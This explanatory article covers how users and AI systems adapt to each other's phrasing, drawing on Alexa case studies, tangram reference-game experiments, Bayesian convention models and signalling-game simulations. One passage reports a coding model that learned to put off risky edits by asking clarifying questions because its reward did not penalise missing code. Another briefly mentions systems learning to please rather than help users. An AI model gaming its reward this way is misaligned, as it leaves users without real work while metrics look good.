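# How users and AI systems adapt to each other's ways of communicating

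## How users and systems adjust to each other

People learn how an AI system responds and change the way they talk to it. Many systems also change in response to their users, either during a conversation or later, when a developer retrains them on records of past use. Research on this mutual adjustment draws on linguistics, game theory, human-computer interaction and machine learning, and much of it examines whether users and systems come to understand each other better.

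In one simple case, a customer asks Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for "Despicable Me", but the speech software transcribes this as "stickable me" and the right album does not play. The customer interrupts, rephrases the request, and gets the album. In early 2020, Amazon's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* described how the company's software analysed millions of customer interactions and learned to replace the wrong transcription with the version that had worked, without anyone labelling the error by hand. The next customer whose request is transcribed as "stickable me" should get the album at the first attempt.

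The *intent* is what the customer wanted. The system cannot observe it directly and must infer it from the customer's words and behaviour. In a *co-adaptation loop*, the user changes how they communicate because of how the system interprets them, and the system changes how it interprets the user because of how they communicate. *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (Holter and El-Assady, 2024) uses "co-adapting" in much the same sense, for learning on both the human and the AI side. Adaptation is *one-sided* when only one party adjusts, as when someone learns to phrase requests for a program that never changes.

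Most recent work concerns language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore reply to questions and instructions. The text a user gives the model is the prompt. The model produces its reply from the text in its context window, which is the amount it can process at once and normally holds the prompt and the earlier turns of the conversation. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine how it turns that text into a reply. Chatting does not change the weights, but developers can change them through further training. Training on human feedback makes the replies people preferred more likely.

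*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user objects. With the objection in the context window, the same model can give the one-word answer, but in a fresh conversation the objection is gone and the fault may well return. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore train the model to keep the correction. They compare how probable each piece of the original reply was with and without the user's objection in view, then adjust the weights so that the probabilities without the objection move towards those with it. After they did this with 14,000 real conversations, all four models they trained scored higher on a test of instruction-following, though only by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points.

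### The loop in notation

McCamish, Termehchy and Ghadakchi (2016), in *A Signaling Game Approach to Data Querying and Interaction*, wrote the loop down for people typing keywords into a database, and their formulation carries over to other systems with little change. Let *U* be the user's rule for choosing expressions, so that $U_{ij}$ is the probability that a user with intent *i* uses expression *j*. Let *S* be the system's rule for interpreting them, so that $S_{j\ell}$ is the probability that the system takes expression *j* to mean *ℓ*. (McCamish and colleagues write *D* for this second rule.) If intent *i* comes up with probability $\pi_i$, and $r_{i\ell}$ scores how well interpretation *ℓ* serves intent *i*, the average success of the pair is

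$$\text{success}(U,S)=\sum_i \pi_i \sum_j U_{ij} \sum_\ell S_{j\ell}\, r_{i\ell}$$

The user expresses a sampled intent, the system interprets that expression, and the result is scored against the original intent.

One example uses universities that share an abbreviation. A user is equally likely to want the ranking of Mississippi State, Michigan State or Missouri State, and she can type "MSU" or "MSU MI". At first she types "MSU" for all three and the database always returns Michigan State, so she gets what she wanted one time in three. In a better arrangement, she types "MSU MI" for Michigan State and "MSU" for the other two. The database returns Michigan State for "MSU MI" and is equally likely to return Mississippi State or Missouri State for "MSU". She then gets what she wanted two times in three.

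McCamish and colleagues give only those two end points, but the halfway cases follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose *U* alone changes. The database still returns Michigan whatever she types, and success stays at one in three. Suppose *S* alone changes. Plain "MSU" now brings up Mississippi or Missouri, which gains on those two exactly what it loses on Michigan: one in three again. Here nothing improves until both rules move. (Two in three is also the most that two expressions can manage for three intents. To do better she needs another, say "MSU MO", and the database has to interpret it correctly.)

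This does not always hold. If the database had started with the better *S*, a user who learned how it responds could have achieved the whole gain alone. But an experiment that keeps one side fixed can miss improvements that require both sides to change.

Each side updates its rule, typically by doing more of what worked before. The user knows her intent, what she typed and what came back, while the system has the expressions, its own answers, and feedback such as a click or a complaint. Neither has access to the other's rule, and they can learn at different speeds. McCamish and colleagues allow for a user who learns much more slowly than the database. They also assume that feedback reflects how well the result fitted the intent, and they leave mistaken clicks out of scope. This assumption is reasonable in a mathematical model but is probably the first to fail in practice.

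### Three timescales

Within a single conversation, the user can change *U* at every turn. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) has a category for the messages students send after ChatGPT has misread them, such as "no i mean without using boolean". The model's weights do not change during the conversation, but its interpretation can, because it interprets each message in light of what is already in the context window. So even a *frozen model*, one whose weights do not change during the period studied, can adjust to its user for as long as the conversation lasts.

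Users carry their habits from one session to the next, but the model carries nothing over unless the product has a memory, meaning stored notes or past exchanges that the software feeds back into the context window. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), users learn which phrasings get useful answers, and a system with memory can then adapt to users who have already adapted to it. By the five-hundredth interaction, each side may be responding to a version of the other that earlier interactions helped to make.

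Fabes and colleagues offer this as a framework, without new data. Large-scale evidence on the user's side shows less dramatic change. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals barely changed, with their messages growing 6 to 10% more complex. The corresponding shifts across the whole user population were about three times as large, because new users behaved differently from the start. These results challenge the idea that the average user steadily refines their prompts, although the study's fairly coarse measures, such as sentence length, type of task and topic, could have missed users learning exactly which words work.

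When the developer retrains the model or releases a new one, it changes *S* for everyone at once, and users may not know. Fabes and colleagues point to silent updates that disrupt a user's established routine and that the user can't trace to anyone's decision. What users type can feed into these changes. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six large US developers as of May 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

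In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that Cursor, which makes a code editor, was releasing new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours, each trained on users' responses to the previous one. At that pace, a model can change between a person's morning and afternoon sessions, and the second and third timescales begin to overlap. Still, memory adjusts a system to one person, while retraining usually pools many people's responses, so a user can find that *S* has changed to suit other people's *U*.

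### Conventions, pacts and things that resemble them

A loop that goes well tends to produce *conventions*. A convention is a stable pairing of an expression with a meaning. It works because each side relies on the other to follow it, though another pairing could have worked as well. For example, "MSU" alone could have meant Michigan State if the user and the database had both used it that way.

A *conceptual pact* is narrower than a convention. It is a temporary agreement between two particular partners about how to refer to something, as when two people looking at abstract shapes come to call one of them "the dinosaur". *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses "convention" only for durable pairings that a whole community shares and "pact" for what two partners work out between them, but notes that several other papers call both conventions. The standard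 way to study either is a *reference game*, an experiment in which one player describes a picture so that the other can pick it out, often repeatedly with the same pictures.

A user and an AI might develop a shorthand that only they understand. *Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026) imagines an AI companion that responds to an absurd mishap with "That cannot be helped" and a raccoon emoji. After enough reuse, the raccoon alone conveys mild, amused resignation and recalls the earlier mishaps. Outsiders could not work out this meaning from the emoji alone, as they could with a public abbreviation, which shortens something they already understand. Ueno adds that a symbol becomes shared only when there is evidence that both sides have taken up its meaning; it is not enough for the AI to produce or define it. In Ueno's prototype, a proposal from the AI therefore cannot by itself change the stored meaning.

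*Surface convergence* is growing similarity in words or style between two speakers, whether or not they understand each other better. It can happen when a user picks up a word from the assistant without its meaning. For example, if the assistant keeps saying that a draft needs better "flow", the user may start asking for better flow too, but mean shorter sentences. The assistant then adds linking phrases, and the drafts get no closer to what the user wants, even though the two now use more of the same words.

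Two partners can use the same words without having agreed on them. Wang and colleagues had pairs of AI models play a reference game, and partners used nearly the same labels. But the overlap was statistically indistinguishable from that between models that had never played together. Human partners did share more wording than people who had not played together, and the gap widened as the game went on. The models' overlap is therefore no evidence that they agreed on wording during the game. They may have described shapes in similar ways from the start.

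The third case, also from Amazon's article about Alexa, is a request that counts as a success because the user gave up. Customers who cannot get Alexa to play an obscure song may ask for a current hit instead. If they let the hit play, Alexa's software records a success. If enough customers settle for the same hit, the system learns to substitute it for the song they wanted. Amazon kept a list of forbidden substitutions to limit the damage, and estimated that the system learned 12 valid substitutions for every invalid one, which it considered acceptable. For people who wanted the obscure song, the loop has got worse while its records show improvement. This is *drift*, a change in a loop that keeps or raises apparent agreement while the system's interpretation moves away from what users mean.

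Oddness alone does not make drift. The raccoon is a long way from any dictionary and yet does its job for both parties.

### Agreement and success

The Alexa case needs two measures. *Agreement* is how well the two sides appear to an observer to fit each other. The signs are that the user accepts the reply, stops rewording, leaves the song on, or uses the same terms as the assistant. *Success at the original intent* is whether the user got what they wanted when they first asked. In the notation above, success compares the final interpretation with *i*, the user's intent before the first attempt, which does not appear in the system's records.

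Most of the time the two presumably rise together, which is why developers can train on agreement. Jackson and colleagues report that after Cursor's model was trained on users' responses, its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both are sensible signs of a better model, but a model can also improve on these measures without helping anyone. In an example from the same article, part of the reward came from the edits the model made, so a model that wrote no code could not be penalised for bad code. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Users do sometimes want such questions, so each exchange could have looked fine on its own. The team changed the reward after noticing that the overall rate of editing was falling.

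Sincere feedback can also mislead. A user who says "much better" after a third attempt may mean only that the reply is better than the second. This is *policy-dependent feedback*, whose meaning depends on how the system currently behaves. A system that stores the comment as praise for the reply itself has misinterpreted it.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's goals change with their circumstances over months, so evaluations that assume a fixed goal stop making sense. Evaluations therefore have to define the original intent as what the user wanted at the time of the request. The assistant has not failed a user who returns months later wanting something else. Changes within a single conversation are harder to interpret, because a user whom the assistant has persuaded and a user who has run out of patience may type the same closing message.

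Reading a transcript more carefully does not always settle whether the user's task was completed. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a conversation had completed the user's main task, they agreed on 62% of the sample. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Many conversations that the study's automatic classifier marked as incomplete had no concrete task, only a user saying "Hi".

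Researchers have better ways to learn what a user intended. In a reference game, the experimenter knows in advance which picture the player has to describe. In ordinary use, researchers can ask users what they meant. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) pairs real conversations with users' own unspoken reasons for being dissatisfied with a reply, so researchers can check their interpretations against something other than what users chose to type.

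### How often researchers measure both sides

Rarely, on the evidence of a September 2026 review. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, sorted 50 works by who adapts to whom:

| Who adapts | Works |
|---|---|
| Nobody (single-shot design) | 23 |
| People adapt to the system | 12 |
| The system adapts to people | 8 |
| Both | 7 |

One of the seven is a theoretical account of how people and AI shape each other across whole societies. The other six include examples of people and robots learning to work together, people and a classifier teaching each other to sort messages, and an AI mediator whose draft statements shift along with a group's opinions. Several of these mainly involve adapting actions or opinions rather than wording.

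Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover the range of mechanisms and stopped searching when new candidates added no new category, so seven in 50 is not an estimate for the field. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) also distinguish one-way from two-way studies. The work they collect on mutual adaptation includes studies from other areas of research, such as one of a person and a robot carrying a table, and one of an interface that decodes muscle signals while its user learns to produce them.

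The figure for duration is probably more serious. Only 11 of Moghaddam and Alipour's 50 works observe people and systems beyond a single episode. A single episode can show a user rewording a request and a model responding to the correction, but not whether either behaves differently the following week.

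## How two people settle on shared wording

Two people who repeatedly mention the same unfamiliar thing soon shorten their name for it. The psychologists Krauss and Weinheimer reported this in 1964, after having people describe the same abstract figures to a partner many times. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical example in which a speaker starts with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, three to six repetitions later, just says "martini". Someone who missed the early rounds often can't tell which figure "martini" refers to.

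Hawkins and colleagues cite Carroll, who later analyzed the 1964 transcripts and found that in three-quarters of them, the short name a pair ended up with had already stood out in an early description, often as its main noun.

### Building a name together

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that a phrase gets shorter with repeated use largely because of what the listener does, and not only because the speaker has practised it. They sat pairs of Stanford students on either side of an opaque screen and gave each student cards showing the same 12 tangrams, black silhouettes that combine seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters shuffled the cards between rounds, and each pair completed six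 rounds in about 25 minutes.

Across eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures, so the shorter descriptions did not lead to many mistakes. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", shortened this to "the person ice skating, with two arms" by the third round, and finished with "the ice skater".

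In the transcripts, the pair settles on a description only when the matcher accepts it, either by saying okay or by letting the director continue. If she isn't sure, she can ask for more, add a detail to check it, or propose her own description. One director described a figure as a person carrying something, then as an upside-down hat. His matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. He did, and he used her phrase in the next round. Pairs completed only 18% of placements with a single plain description and an okay in the first round, but 88% by the fifth.

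Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain the pattern by *least collaborative effort*, the idea that partners try to minimize their combined work. A director may therefore knowingly offer a poor description if the matcher can fix it faster than the director can plan a better one. The principle also helps explain which names survive. By the sixth round, 77% of references relied only on what a figure resembled, with no geometry, and a single idea like "ice skater" is easier to agree on than a list of triangles and their positions.

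Descriptions got shorter partly because a director needs fewer words when fewer cards remain. Within the first round, they got 4.6 words shorter with each position filled. In the sixth round, they got only 0.4 words shorter per position, although the number of remaining cards shrank in the same way. Some of this difference was unavoidable, since an eight-word description leaves little to cut. But even as a share of average length, the drop per position roughly halved, from 11% to 5%.

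### What happens when the partner changes

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested whether a pair settles on "the ice skater" because it is the best name for that figure and takes a few rounds to find. If so, the director should keep using it with a new matcher. The study replaced the matcher after six rounds with someone who had spent those rounds in one of four places, and the director knew which. Eight groups of three students took part in each version.

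| Where the new matcher had been | Words per figure, last round with old matcher | Words per figure, first round with new matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, silent, with a view of the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| In the next room, hearing and seeing everything by video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| In the same room, hearing but not seeing the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| In another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

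When directors were paired with a complete newcomer, their descriptions rose from 8.2 words to 30.4. They had needed 40.7 in the opening round with their first partner, so practice helped, but only in that round. After it, the second partnership took about as many words as the first had. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found no sign in the transcripts that directors tried announcing the names they had already developed ("let's call this one stair climber").

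Directors changed how they introduced a figure, as well as repairing descriptions that had failed. In this version, only 1% of their opening phrases were of the "someone who looks like" kind in the last round with the old matcher, compared with 57% with the newcomer.

The result for the video watchers is harder to interpret. They had the same information as the students who sat beside the director, yet directors gave them longer descriptions. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that people are more confident about common ground with someone who was a party to the conversation. The result fits that conclusion, but the video version ran at a different university from the others, though the groups looked similar in the first six rounds. Eight groups per version is also a small sample for such a fine distinction.

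Brennan and Clark (1996) studied what partners agree on when they come to share a name for an object. As Hawkins and colleagues describe the experiment, speakers first had to pick out a shoe among quite different objects, so "the shoe" was enough. The experimenters then surrounded it with other shoes, and speakers switched to something like "the pennyloafer". When the original objects came back, many speakers kept saying "pennyloafer", even though "shoe" would have been enough. They were keeping to a conceptual pact, an agreement with their partner about how to see the object. Brennan and Clark also found that hedges such as "sort of" were more common in early rounds, when a name was still a proposal.

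### Priming, design for the listener, or learning from success

There are three competing explanations. One is *priming*, in which hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to produce the same one soon afterwards. Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, based an account of conversation on it. They argue that partners copy each other's words and grammar largely automatically, and that alignment at one level leads to alignment at others, including their mental pictures of what they are discussing. On this view, people need to work out what is in the other person's mind only when priming and simple repairs have failed.

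The account is strongest at explaining how readily partners adopt the same scheme. Pickering and Garrod draw on an experiment in which pairs described their positions in a maze to each other. Some pairs talked about shapes, such as an "upside down T shape", while others counted along paths from a corner. The schemes could be quite idiosyncratic, but both members of a pair used the same one. Pickering and Garrod argue that it would be wasteful for each player to maintain one scheme for speaking and another for understanding the partner.

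Priming explains less clearly why descriptions get shorter. If a director uses a 41-word description and the matcher adopts it, the pair should settle on all 41 words. Hawkins and colleagues point to a 1966 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their descriptions even when the listener could not speak and the only feedback was a signal that the choice was right. When the signals showed repeated errors, speakers kept their descriptions long. The listener supplied no words to copy in either case.

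The change of partner is just as hard to explain by priming, because "stair climber" is still fresh in the director's mind when the new partner sits down. Brennan and Metzing (2004), in *Two steps forward, one step back*, objected that the priming account ignores evidence of this kind. Pickering and Garrod, in *The interactive-alignment model*, replied by defending a minimal role for modelling the other person. Others took positions in between. Krauss and Pardo (2004), in *Is alignment always the result of automatic priming?*, wanted to add processes that are less automatic than priming but not fully deliberate, and *Interactive alignment* (2004) proposed memory retrieval as the mechanism instead. Retrieval might better explain what happens with a new partner, if seeing the old one helps bring the old name to mind.

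Clark's own explanation is that speakers design what they say for a particular listener, given what the two of them have established so far. This easily explains what happens when the partner changes, and it is hard to see how else to explain why the director used half as many words with a silent student beside them as with a newcomer. The pennyloafer example is weaker evidence, because a speaker would keep using the name whether they were honouring a pact or had merely got into the habit.

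The weakness of listener design is that it explains little about how people manage it. Pickering and Garrod complain that work in this tradition describes what speakers are trying to achieve but rarely how they produce a sentence. The theory also doesn't specify how much evidence of understanding a director needs before risking the short name.

The remaining explanation is that speakers simply become more likely to repeat what worked and less likely to repeat what failed. Theorists have studied this rule mostly in signalling games, in which players start with no shared meanings. This rule explains well why pairs keep using a name once it has worked, and why different pairs end up with different names. Models that ignore who the partner is have also done well at predicting how large groups of anonymous players converge on a name.

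But rewarding a long description should produce more long descriptions. Some modellers get round this by having speakers drop words at random and keep the shorter version if it works. People don't seem to do that. In Hupet and Chantraine (1992), which Hawkins and colleagues also discuss, people repeatedly described the same things for an imaginary partner who would read the descriptions later. Their descriptions didn't get shorter, and some got longer. When people shorten a description for a real partner, they tend to drop a whole clause at once.

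### A model of learning what a partner means

Hawkins and colleagues propose a model, CHAI (Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference), in which the speaker also learns from experience. Success changes the speaker's beliefs about what words mean to this partner, rather than directly reinforcing a phrase. The speaker then chooses a phrase based on those beliefs.

The speaker starts with beliefs about $\phi_k$, the meanings that partner *k* attaches to words. In the notation used earlier for users and databases, $\phi_k$ is one side's guess at the other side's rule *S*. The speaker doesn't know $\phi_k$, so they assign probabilities to the possibilities. For example, a doctor should allow for a new patient not knowing what "sclerotic aorta" means, but be fairly sure that the patient knows "dog".

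Next comes the choice of words. Suppose the speaker wants the partner to pick *i* and is considering expression *j*. Its score is

$$V(j;i)=(1-w)\sum_{\phi_k}P(\phi_k)\,\log L(i\mid j,\phi_k)\;-\;w\,c(j)$$

Here $L(i\mid j,\phi_k)$ is the chance that the partner picks *i* on hearing *j*, if the partner's meanings are $\phi_k$. The term $c(j)$ is the number of words in *j*, and *w* sets how much the speaker cares about brevity. The score is how well the expression should work, averaged over the meanings the partner might give it, minus a penalty for length. The logarithm lowers the score much more for a confident misunderstanding than for a 50/50 guess. The speaker is more likely to choose expressions with higher scores.

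After each exchange the speaker updates. Write $D_k$ for what has happened so far with partner *k*, and $\Theta$ for the speaker's picture of how people in the community generally use words. Then

$$P(\phi_k,\Theta\mid D_k)\;\propto\;P(D_k\mid\phi_k)\,P(\phi_k\mid\Theta)\,P(\Theta)$$

A set of meanings becomes more believable to the speaker if it fits what this partner did, if it would be normal in the community as the speaker pictures it, and if that picture was plausible to begin with. The listener makes the same kind of inference about the speaker.

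#### An example with numbers

Say there are two figures on the table, and the director wants the matcher to pick the one that looks like a skater, or possibly a ballerina. The director thinks there is a 55% chance the matcher would take "skater" to mean this figure and a 45% chance she would take it to mean the other. The same odds apply independently to "ballerina". The director can use either word or both.

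Suppose the matcher picks the right figure 99 times in 100 when both words point to it, and once in 100 when both point to the wrong one. If the words point to different figures, she ignores them and guesses. The 55%, the guessing rule and the *w* of 0.24 come from Hawkins and colleagues; the 99 and the 1 are assumed values added to complete their example.

If the director uses both words, there is a 30% chance that both are understood, a 50% chance that they clash, and a 20% chance that both mislead. The average logarithm is about −1.28. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 0.48 for the two words gives a score of −1.45. "Skater" alone misleads 45% of the time, so its average is −2.08 and its score, after a smaller penalty for length, is −1.82. The longer description scores higher because a clash makes the matcher guess, which is much better than her being sure of the wrong figure.

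Now the matcher picks the right figure. That was nearly certain if she understood both words, an even chance if they clashed, and very unlikely if both misled her. The probabilities of 30, 50 and 20% therefore become roughly 55, 45 and 0.4%. The director has never tried "skater" alone, but now thinks it has a 77% chance of being understood. If the director repeats the long description and it keeps working, the scores change as follows:

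| Successes so far | Chance that "skater" alone is understood | Score of both words | Score of "skater" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | −1.45 | −1.82 |
| 1 | 77% | −0.73 | −1.05 |
| 2 | 85% | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 91% | −0.58 | −0.55 |

After three successes, the short label is the better choice. It takes four if older exchanges count for a fifth less with every trial, as in Hawkins and colleagues' simulations. "Ballerina" would score the same as "skater", so the director picks one at random to try first. Once that word has worked on its own, it scores higher than the other, and the pair has a convention.

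The example also shows how one error can lead to another. If the matcher picks the wrong figure, the director learns how she interpreted the words, and she learns what the director meant. Each may then move towards the other's original meaning, so they can misunderstand each other again.

The model has only two words and two figures, which is much simpler than a 41-word description of a tangram. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that the rule that clashing words cancel out is crude. But the model offers a reason why speakers start with long descriptions and why they later stop using them, which simple reinforcement does not.

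#### Carrying a name over to someone new

The community level, $\Theta$, shapes what the speaker expects of a stranger. One partner who understands "skater" might just be unusual, so the speaker mostly starts again with the next partner. If the second and third partners understand it too, it is more likely that the whole community uses the name, and the speaker can open with the short name. Statisticians use the term partial pooling for this way of carrying over some, but not all, of what the speaker learns from one partner to the next.

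Hawkins and colleagues tested this on 92 people recruited online, in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 trials with each of the other three members in turn, using four tangrams. Descriptions got shorter with each partner and longer again when the partner changed, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than the first for the previous one. In simulations, only the version of the model with partial pooling produced all of these patterns. A version that treats all partners as one person did not produce the lengthening, and a version that treats every partner as a complete stranger did not produce the shorter first descriptions.

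The evidence on the names themselves is weaker. People who were not currently paired came to use more similar wording, as the model predicts, but two names counted as a match if they shared just one content word. In the version of the model that treats all partners as one, agreement within pairs dropped from 99% to 85% after a change of partner. The researchers found no such drop among their participants, though with 23 groups they could have missed a small one.

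### What the process needs

The conditions were favourable, partly because both players could see the same figures. A name is little use to someone who has never seen what it refers to. The students who overheard the directors without seeing the cards had heard every name, but they still needed 45.5 words per figure, more than complete newcomers.

Effort also has to carry a penalty for both people. If *w* is zero in the example above, the two-word description still scores higher than the short label after three successes (−0.13 against −0.41). Further successes would narrow the gap but never reverse it, so the director would have no reason to prefer the short label. The matcher's effort has to count too, because otherwise the director could leave any amount of clarifying to her and would have little reason to plan a good description.

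Experiments also tend to give people more feedback than ordinary conversation does. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs told pairs about their mistakes after every round, and Hawkins and colleagues revealed the right answer after every trial and paid a bonus for getting it. Names shorten less without some evidence of understanding, as Krauss and Weinheimer found when people spoke into a tape recorder. Ordinary conversation provides more of that evidence than a tape recorder but less than these experiments. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who rejects a description risks offending the speaker or looking slow, and may pretend to understand in the hope that things will become clear later. A misplaced card exposes the misunderstanding in a matching game, but in ordinary conversation it may go unnoticed for weeks.

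Finally, each side has to remember the other. Hawkins and colleagues gave every partner a coloured avatar so players would know who they were talking to. Forgetting a little can help, because it keeps an early misunderstanding from having a permanent effect, but a player who forgot everything between rounds would have to start every round with the long description.

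## When two learners converge, settle badly or cycle

The pairs in the tangram experiments nearly always ended up with short names that worked. A simple argument suggests that a user and an AI system should manage the same thing if both keep learning:

1. Both sides do better when the system understands the user.
2. After each attempt, both find out whether it did.
3. Both tend to repeat what worked.
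4. So they will reach a good convention.

Mathematical models are useful for testing this because a modeller can make the first three statements true in a model, then check whether the fourth follows. It does in the smallest model, but not always in a model with one more intent and one more phrase.

### Signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the standard model, the *signalling game*, in 1969. A *sender* observes which of several states of the world holds and sends a signal to a *receiver*, who cannot see the state and has to choose an act. Each state has one right act. Both players get the same reward if the receiver chooses it, and nothing otherwise. Here the user is the sender, the system is the receiver, the states are the user's intents, and the signals are phrases. No phrase means anything at the start. A *signalling system* is an arrangement in which every intent leads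 to the right act.

Lewis had highly rational players in mind. Brian Skyrms, also a philosopher, asked whether players could converge by trial and error alone. The simplest version, called simple reinforcement, can be pictured with urns. The user has an urn for each intent, which starts with one ball for every phrase. The system has an urn for each phrase, which starts with one ball for every possible reading. The user draws a ball from the urn for her intent and says the phrase on it. The system draws a ball from the urn for that phrase and acts on the reading. Both put their balls back, and if the act was right, each adds a matching ball to the same urn. Otherwise, the urns stay the same. The contents of the urns are the rules *U* and *S* from earlier.

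*Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, proves that with two phrases and two equally common intents, players who learn this way reach a signalling system with probability one. Skyrms (2014), in *Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error*, sketches the reason. The average movement of the process always increases a certain quantity, so the process can't cycle and must settle. It can settle only at one of the two signalling systems or at an arrangement in which the phrase carries no information about the intent, and the probability of settling at such an arrangement is zero.

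Whether the players share a reward affects the outcome. *Some dynamics of signaling games*, by Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, also considers players whose interests conflict. If their interests are completely opposed, no stable arrangement transmits any information, and the players may keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. If their interests partly overlap, the sender may end up using a signal reliably only some of the time. A system that learns to please its users rather than help them, which a later section discusses, is presumably a case of partial overlap.

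### Two intents that share a phrase

Now take three intents and three phrases. A user wants a draft shortened, its grammar corrected, or its tone made more formal, each equally often. She can say "tidy", "smooth" or "polish". Suppose that she and the system have arrived at this arrangement:

| What she wants | What she says | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter text | "tidy" (56%) or "smooth" (44%) | Shortens it |
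| Correct grammar | "polish" | Corrects the grammar (62%) or makes it formal (38%) |
| Formal tone | "polish" | Corrects the grammar (62%) or makes it formal (38%) |

Her success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.62)+\tfrac{1}{3}(0.38)=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The 62 and 38 could be any two numbers that add up to 100, and the answer would be the same.

There are enough phrases to do better, but neither side can improve things alone. If she tries "smooth" when she wants a formal tone, the system shortens the text. If the system starts to read "smooth" as a request for formality, it misreads her when she wants shorter text, without any benefit, because she asks for formality with "polish". They would have to change together. Game theorists call this a *partial pooling equilibrium* because two of the intents are pooled under one phrase.

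The percentages in the table show where one simulated run in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006) ended after a million rounds. Barrett ran the urn process 1,000 times for each size of game. It failed to reach a signalling system in 9.6% of runs with three intents and three phrases, 21.9% with four of each, and 59.4% with eight of each. Longer runs helped only slightly. With four intents, the failure rate was 23.2% after 100,000 rounds and still 19% after 100 million, though the latter figure comes from only 100 runs.

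Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that these outcomes can be permanent rather than a stage in slow learning. They also proved that, on average, the chance of success never falls from one round to the next. So a pair can improve steadily and still level off at a success rate of two thirds.

The ceiling on success depends on how intents are linked to the phrases that the user keeps using for them. Hu and colleagues showed that any pattern of links has some chance of becoming permanent, as long as every intent and phrase has a link and each connected group contains only one intent or only one phrase. Their formula for success then reduces to the number of groups divided by the number of intents. The drafting example has two groups and three intents, so its success rate is two thirds. With eight intents and eight phrases, there could also be only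 two groups, if one intent took seven of the phrases and the other seven intents shared the last one. Success would then be one in four. The theorem therefore contradicts Barrett's conjecture that success never settles below one half when there are enough phrases. Such outcomes must be very rare, though, since none of the 1,000 runs with eight intents ended in one.

### Common and rare intents

People ask for some things much more often than others, and this makes the problem worse. Barrett also ran the game with three phrases and three intents of unequal frequency, 100 times for each setting:

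| Frequency of the three intents | Runs with full success | Where the other runs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 67% success |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 69% | 70% success |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 42% | 75% success |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 12% | 80% success (80% of runs) or 60% (8% of runs) |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0% | 90% success (63% of runs) or 80% (37% of runs) |

The last row is worrying because a developer might be fairly happy with its 80% success rate, even though the system gives the common reading whatever the user says. Anyone with either of the rarer intents fails every time, and simple reinforcement doesn't help them because it only strengthens pairings that have already succeeded.

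Even with only two intents, learners can settle badly if one intent is more common. Huttegger and colleagues report a proof that, in a closely related model of evolving populations, some starting points lead to receivers who always choose the act for the more common intent. As of 2014, Skyrms knew of no equivalent proof for the urn process, but simulations of it sometimes ended the same way.

People have similar difficulties in the laboratory. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues ran sessions with six senders and six receivers, whom a computer paired at random in every round. Each sender saw a symbol and chose one of several meaningless signals to send. With two equally common symbols, groups developed conventions quickly. They were less likely to do so when there were three symbols, or when one of two symbols was much more common than the other, as the theory predicts.

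### Ways out of a shared phrase

The failures so far depend a good deal on the learning rule. Under simple reinforcement, players add a ball after each success but change nothing after a failure. When Barrett had them also remove a ball after each failure, the share of runs reaching full success in the game with four intents rose from 78.1% to 99.2%. Removing two balls per failure lowered it to 76.0%, because players then abandoned good pairings after a few unlucky draws. The right balance also depends on the size of the game. With eight intents, adding one ball per success and removing one per failure left about a fifth of runs below 50% success.

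Spare phrases help too. In another set of simulations with three intents, adding a fourth phrase cut Barrett's failure rate from 12% to 1.5%, and none of the 200 runs with a fifth phrase failed. That is encouraging for language, since a user can always think of another way to say something, but it is less clear that people take advantage of this. In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2021) gave groups of 12 people two intents and either two, three or six signals. Seven of eight sessions approached a full convention with two signals, six of eight with three, and five of eight with six. The numbers are too small to show that extra signals do harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. Receivers had to remember what every signal meant, including some that only one sender used.

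Skyrms proposes a different rule, *probe and adjust*. Each player normally repeats what they did last time in the same situation. Occasionally a player tries something at random, keeps it if it does better than last time, drops it if it does worse, and chooses between the two at random if there is no difference. With at least as many phrases as intents, players using this rule reach full success with probability one, even if some intents are rarer than others.

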